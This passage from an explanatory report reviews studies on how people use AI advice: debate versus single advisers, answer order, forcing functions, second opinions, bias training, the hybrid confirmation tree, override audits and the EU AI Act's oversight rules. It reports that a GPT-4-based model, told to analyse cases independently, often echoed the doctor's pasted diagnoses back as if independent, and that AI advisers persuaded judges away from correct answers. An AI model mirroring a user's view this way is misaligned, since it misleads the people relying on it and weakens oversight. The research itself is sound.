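| What the single adviser argued for | Sessions | Judges who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's answer, which was right | 135 | 10% |
| The judge's answer, which was wrong | 90 | 19% |
| The opposite answer, which was right | 83 | 75% |
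| The opposite answer, which was wrong | 140 | 51% |

When the adviser disagreed with them, judges changed their answer in about 60% of sessions, and they gave up half of their correct answers. When the adviser supported a wrong answer, most judges kept it, which is false confirmation. But their readiness to switch when the adviser disagreed is evidence against strong confirmation bias. Debate seems to have helped mainly by keeping judges from giving up correct answers when they heard a persuasive argument for a wrong one.

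The comparison also favours debate because the single adviser was wrong half the time, and few people would use such an adviser. The judges were right in 84% of sessions when the single adviser argued for the truth and in 37% when it did not. If they reacted the same way to more reliable advisers, they would be as accurate as with debate when using an adviser that was right 70% of the time, and 79% accurate when using one that was right 90% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method of this kind helped human judges more than a leading model's own best answer did. In their preliminary experiment, people who could talk to a model and read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, while the model alone was right 75%.

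Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, repeated the comparison between debate and a single adviser with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific topics. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after judges read a debate, but stayed about the same with a single adviser (51% before and 49% after). The debate group had more room to improve because it began below chance. The groups were also small enough that the final gap of 9 points could easily be accidental.

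Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of several judges. A vote among the judges was right 43% of the time before they each read the debate and 62.5% of the time afterwards. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

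## Interventions and how well they work

A bank can try to help its officers use a model better by changing what they read, for example by giving them natural frequencies, contrastive explanations or debates between models. It can also leave the model's output unchanged and change the procedure around it: when officers see it, how they think about it, whether they have the final say, and which decisions someone checks afterwards.

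Relying less on a model can make decisions worse. Suppose an officer is right in 80% of cases and the model in 85%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, only the officer will be right in 120 and only the model in 170. A warning that makes the officer 10 percentage points less likely to switch to the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right, will prevent 12 errors and cause 17. To improve this officer's decisions, an intervention has to make the officer better at telling good advice from bad, or more likely to follow the model.

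### Answering before seeing the output

The simplest change is to have officers record their own judgement before they see the model's output. The model's figure then can't anchor that judgement, and the bank has a record of what they thought independently. But once officers have recorded an answer, confirmation bias may lead them to defend it and discount output that contradicts it.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's predictions together with the image. The other eight answered first, then saw the predictions and could revise their answers. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the predictions at once also reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

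Those who answered first rarely changed their answers, revising only 70 of 10,560, and about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Whether this helped them depended on whether the AI was right. The table covers the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, so the correct answers are fairly certain.

| Order of work | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
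|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's predictions at once | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

On these figures, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time. That threshold is rough because the differences behind it are small compared with their margins of error, but the AI was correct on 94% of all findings. Across the same findings, the radiologists were 91% accurate when they saw the predictions from the start and 90% accurate when they answered first.

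Radiologists who answered first took about 190 seconds per image, the same as the other group. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though with so few participants this gap could be due to chance. When they reported something the AI had not flagged, they also wanted a colleague's opinion less often (6% of the time, compared with 11%). If that difference is real, committing to an answer made them less interested in a second opinion from either the AI or a colleague.

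In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. About half the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's rating. The others first confirmed or changed the rating, then gave their own judgement.

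In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of the people who answered before seeing it judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. In the first two cases, only 35% of the people who answered first judged both correctly, compared with 63% of the other group. These figures show how strongly the AI influenced people, but they don't show that answering first leads to better final decisions, because one group had not yet received any advice. After seeing the wrong rating, the accuracy of those who had answered first fell from 66% to 43%. This was not reliably better than the 34% that the other group achieved when they confirmed or changed the rating.

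Few people in either group accepted the wrong rating (25 of 150 overall), but another 67 settled on "medium", which was also wrong. Agudo and colleagues therefore found that people who answer first can still change their answer in response to the AI, whereas the radiologists mostly kept theirs. The radiologists were experts at a familiar task, so they had better reasons to trust their first answer, though the AI was more accurate than they were.

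### When the model sees the person's answer

The order in which a person and a language model answer also affects the model's output. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4 in one of two orders. Some saw the model's analysis first. Others answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the chat and received an analysis that compared their view with the model's.

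Doctors who saw the model's analysis before answering averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the model. The 3-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the analysis first scored about 9 points higher on the part of the test that covered the final diagnosis and next steps.

The procedure protected the doctors' judgement from the model's influence, but their answers influenced the model's output. The model did not reliably follow its instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. The researchers compared its analyses with doctors' first answers in a sample of 58 cases. The model's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor who pasted in a wrong diagnosis could therefore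 get it back as an apparently independent opinion.

Models differ widely in how much a clinician's flawed reasoning misleads them. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published medical cases. When they added a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, the models became less likely to list it, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was nearly 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, but Gemini 3 Pro showed no drop at its high reasoning setting. Good reasoning from a clinician made the models more likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 points on average, but some of this gain came from copying, because the clinician's list included the answer.

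Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered some of the lost accuracy. A hospital could also avoid the problem by giving the model only the case and withholding its analysis until the doctor has answered. This would take few resources, and any agreement between the doctor and the model would be better evidence.

At least one large screening trial has used a similar order. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial read each mammogram without the AI's marks before looking at it with them. The AI also selected which mammograms needed a second reader, which almost halved the reading workload. The trial compared the whole procedure with standard screening, so it can't show how much the reading order contributed to the increase in cancers found.

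### Making people stop and think

Other procedures are meant to change how people think about an output once they can see it. Psychologists call them cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick judgement and force a slower one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing functions, which are meant to make people think about an AI's suggestion before accepting it. The 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. They either had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click a button to see it. All three procedures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with ordinary displays of suggestions and explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution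 Plans* (2026) describes this trade-off as a central challenge, since too much friction can also raise mental effort and harm performance.

According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, forcing functions are more helpful to people with a high "need for cognition", the tendency to take on mental effort that a task doesn't require. An officer who accepts outputs to avoid thinking may therefore gain the least from a forced pause.

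Forcing procedures do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that such procedures can even increase automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors. A doctor who has to dismiss a warning fifty times a day will probably stop reading it.

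A pause also doesn't direct what people think about, so an officer who dislikes a score can spend the extra time looking for more reasons to reject it. "Considering the opposite" is meant to prevent this by telling people what to ask themselves. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) returned to the two invented studies of the death penalty. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. The second instruction reduced bias more than the first.

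An officer who welcomes a risk score of 60 could similarly ask whether they would have checked the data for mistakes if the score had been 20. The question takes seconds and directly targets one-sided interpretation. However, the death-penalty studies were balanced, so neither deserved more belief, whereas a model that is right 85% of the time usually should be believed. Officers who looked for objections to every output would find plausible ones even when the output was correct. The question is likely to be most useful when the officer and the model agree, because people already look for faults in outputs that contradict them.

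### Second opinions and dissenters

A second opinion can supply objections that a person would not think of. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments in which people saw another opinion as well as an AI's recommendation. When the second opinion always appeared, people followed wrong recommendations less often but also rejected more correct ones. The effect was the same whether the opinion came from another person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask for a peer's opinion, they sometimes relied less on wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones.

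Letting people choose when to ask for a second opinion also has a weakness, because they ask when they are in doubt, and an output that matches their judgement removes doubt. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw the AI's predictions immediately wanted a colleague's opinion on only 1% of the findings that both they and the AI reported. A rule that left the choice to them would rarely catch errors that the AI had confirmed.

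An organisation can also assign someone to disagree. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model in this role in group discussions. A version that argued against the AI's recommendation showed potential to help groups rely on the AI more appropriately, usually without adding much to their workload.

If a dissenter objects to every recommendation, however, the fact that it objects has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence that a recommendation is wrong. Only its reasons can help, and people sometimes misjudge them. In the experiment on Covid-19 claims, judges gave up half of their correct answers when a single AI adviser argued against those answers. A persuasive dissenter could likewise talk a group out of good recommendations, so the group also needs to hear the best case for each recommendation.

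### Training people to notice bias

Training takes place earlier than any of these procedures and, if it works, requires nothing extra for each decision. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested a single session in which people either watched a video or played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback. One experiment covered confirmation bias and two other biases, and another covered representativeness and two others. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. The benefits extended to kinds of problem that the training had not covered.

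People who have just taken a course on bias may do well on a test because they know what it is for. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, avoided this problem by measuring bias in a business case that 290 graduate students solved as part of their courses. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and the students did not know that it measured bias. Those who happened to take the training before the case were less likely than those who took it afterwards to choose the inferior solution that fitted the case's initial hypothesis. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test, although course timetables rather than random assignment determined who trained first, and each student made only one decision.

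People did not make decisions with AI in either study. The benefits of training spread to problems that weren't taught, which gives some reason to expect training to help with model outputs, but it wouldn't address every cause of error. For example, the radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiment would not have learned from a course on confirmation bias how much their evidence overlapped with the model's.

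Training may also change how much advice people take. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes an experiment on human advice in which training reduced people's biases and led them to take more advice. Taking more advice would help the officer from the start of this section, for whom a 10-point rise in switching would correct 17 errors and cause 12. It would have harmed radiologists like those in the mammogram experiment who already followed too many wrong suggestions. An employer could test which effect dominates with AI by training a random half of its staff, then giving everyone outputs that vary both in whether they are right and in whether they agree with the person's own judgement.

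### Letting a second person settle disagreements

All these procedures leave one person to weigh their own judgement against the model's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a procedure that avoids this, in which a person and a model judge each case separately. Their answer is final if they agree, and otherwise a second person decides the case.

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two people's accuracies and $m$ the model's. If all errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

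$$p_1 m + p_1(1-m)p_2 + (1-p_1)\,m\,p_2$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the model are both right. The second term covers cases where only the first person is right and the second person sides with the first. The third term covers cases where only the model is right and the second person sides with the model.

Suppose people are right 80% of the time, the model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. If a second person decides the cases where the first person and the model disagree, the final answer would be right 91% of the time (0.680 + 0.096 + 0.136). The first person and the model disagree in 29% of cases, so each case takes an average of 1.29 human judgements. A majority vote of three people, with the third judging only when the first two disagree, would be right 90% of the time and take an average of 2.32 judgements per case.

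The tree corrects an error only if the error causes a disagreement. When the first person and the model make the same mistake, nobody looks at the case again. The next table shows the effect of varying how often they make the same mistake, with everyone's accuracy held constant and the second person assumed to be right in 80% of disagreements.

| Cases in 1,000 that the first person and model both get wrong | Disagreements | Final answers that are right |
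|---|---|---|
| 30 (independent errors) | 290 | 912 |
| 100 | 150 | 870 |
| 150 (every model error shared) | 50 | 840 |

The model alone would get 850 right, so in the last row the procedure does worse than using no people at all. Errors that the two people share lower the total further. In the middle row, the model is right and the first person wrong in 100 of the disagreements, and the reverse is true in the other 50. A second person who tends to make the same mistakes as the first might be right in only 50 of the 100 and 45 of the 50. The total would then be 845, again below the model's score.

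Berger and colleagues applied the tree to existing human and machine judgements in six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and rearrests. In all six, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the model alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset. In five of the six, people's answers were more closely related to each other's than to the machine's, so the second person often repeated the first person's mistake.

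### The tree compared with ordinary advice

*Beyond AI advice*, a second paper by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides. The comparison used ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The difference arose from cases where a person and the AI disagreed.

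| When the person and the AI disagree | Advised person ends up right | Second person in the tree is right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who got advice mostly kept their own answers, whether or not the AI was right. At these rates, an officer who is right 80% of the time and consults an 85% accurate model would end up right about 83% of the time, less often than the model alone. In the tree, the second person has no earlier answer to defend and needs to judge only the case, not the advice.

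The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets, so the tree was more accurate overall. If those two differences stayed the same, the tree and advised people would be equally accurate at an AI accuracy of about 53%.

The comparison favours the tree in one respect, because the tree used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases and the usual arrangement never did. An organisation could instead use that extra staff time for something else, such as having a second advised person review difficult cases. People paired with a weak second person did slightly worse in the tree than with AI advice, so Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled staff for this role. The researchers built every tree from judgements that people had already made for other purposes.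 In practice, someone who knows that they only see disputed cases might take more care, or might guess that a colleague and the model disagreed.

A hospital could use the tree to choose which errors to avoid. If it set the model to call a tumour malignant on slight evidence, more tumours that the first doctor thought harmless would go to a second doctor. The hospital would miss fewer cancers but treat more harmless tumours as malignant.

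*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) argues for testing any joint procedure against both the person alone and the AI alone. In its re-analysis of melanoma diagnoses, clinicians with AI support were 8.4 points more accurate than clinicians alone but 2.1 points less accurate than the AI alone. Such results raise the question of why people should take part. Berger and colleagues defend human involvement on legal and ethical grounds, since a person can answer for a decision, and they point out that every answer from the tree has at least one person's approval.

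*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the algorithm decide and that human experts review a case only on appeal. As with the Indian lending tool that matched lenders with borrowers automatically, nobody's stereotypes would affect the ordinary decision. But appeals would correct only some errors, because borrowers have a reason to appeal a wrong refusal but not a wrong approval. The expert would also know the model's decision before judging the case, unless the rules of appeal prevented it.

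### Checking overrides, and agreements too

An organisation can also keep its existing procedure but record each person's first judgement, the model's output and the final decision, so that it can later find out which overrides were justified.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) covers records of over 100,000 scans that nearly 400 radiologists read with an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. Some rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all. Radiologists rejected 30% of the positive findings at first and 12% by the second year.

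That fall could mean that the radiologists had learned how good the AI was, or that they had stopped checking it. Both are plausible because the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the period. Only outcomes can distinguish the two explanations. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not find, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days that there was no clot. This is a good reason to review those overrides, but the 54% is not an error rate, because treatment may have dissolved some of the clots and patients who had another scan may have differed from those who did not.

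An audit of overrides alone would miss false confirmations, because they involve no override. The organisation should also check a random sample of cases in which the person and the model agreed. With the officer and model from the earlier example, 30 of every 710 agreed answers are wrong if their errors are independent, so a sample of 200 would contain about 8 errors. If they are both wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases, the sample would contain about 24. A hospital could also use such an audit to find out whether it could safely treat agreement as final, as the confirmation tree does.

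Recording people's decisions can change what they decide if disagreeing takes extra work, as it did in the experiment with emissions tables. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists for written reasons when they disagree with the AI about a critical finding. This could reduce careless overrides, but it might increase automation bias because agreeing would take less work. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions would remove the incentive to agree, though it would take more time.

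### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must enable the people who oversee these systems to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on an output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and the later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

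Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They warn that providers may treat their duty under it as just telling users that automation bias exists, and argue that courts and regulators should read it as requiring measures that reduce the bias. They also think the law puts the duty on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The provider of a credit model controls the screen and the instructions, but the bank that uses the model controls its officers' workload, training and accountability, which also affect how much the officers over-rely on the model. The Act requires the bank to choose competent overseers, but not to make them aware of automation bias.

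Warning people that an AI makes mistakes might help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people sorted images of tissue samples for an imaginary disease, with help from an AI that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. In the first of three experiments, with 175 students, people followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions if they had read that it was wrong 20% of the time than if they had read that it was right 80% of the time. They also repeated its mistakes less when they later worked without it. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors also reduced this repetition.

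The warnings took almost no effort to add, but in the third experiment, people who had both a warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone. The task was easy without help, so the AI could do little to improve their accuracy. With a harder task and a more useful AI, the same warning could also lead people to reject good advice.

Laux and Ruschemeier warn that because the law names only automation bias, providers could comply by designing systems that encourage people to correct outputs too often, for instance by stressing doubts about each result. The law's drafting history does not explain why it mentions no other bias. One possible justification is that lawmakers would rather tolerate human errors than let decisions pass to machines, though those errors also harm people, such as an applicant whom an officer wrongly refuses.

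A loan officer who dismisses every score that contradicts their judgement is not at risk of automation bias, and a reminder not to over-rely on the model may make them more confident in dismissing those scores. The reminder would not prevent false confirmation either, because an officer who already agreed with the score would not feel that they were relying on the model. It could also increase unequal treatment by encouraging people to depart from the model's recommendations. In Kentucky, most of the racial gap in bail decisions after the reform came from judges who departed from the recommendation.

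Enforcement will be difficult even for automation bias, which the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision can't prove it, and that for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been. They propose that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on how people use AI, and that both providers and users should be accountable. Records of officers' first judgements, the model's outputs and the outcomes would show a regulator how often officers follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong.

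Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further than awareness of bias when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features. At least two competent people must normally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Like the confirmation tree, this rule sets a procedure, and it applies even when the first person agrees with the system. Its value depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. If both see the system's match before they compare the photographs, the same wrong suggestion can mislead them both.
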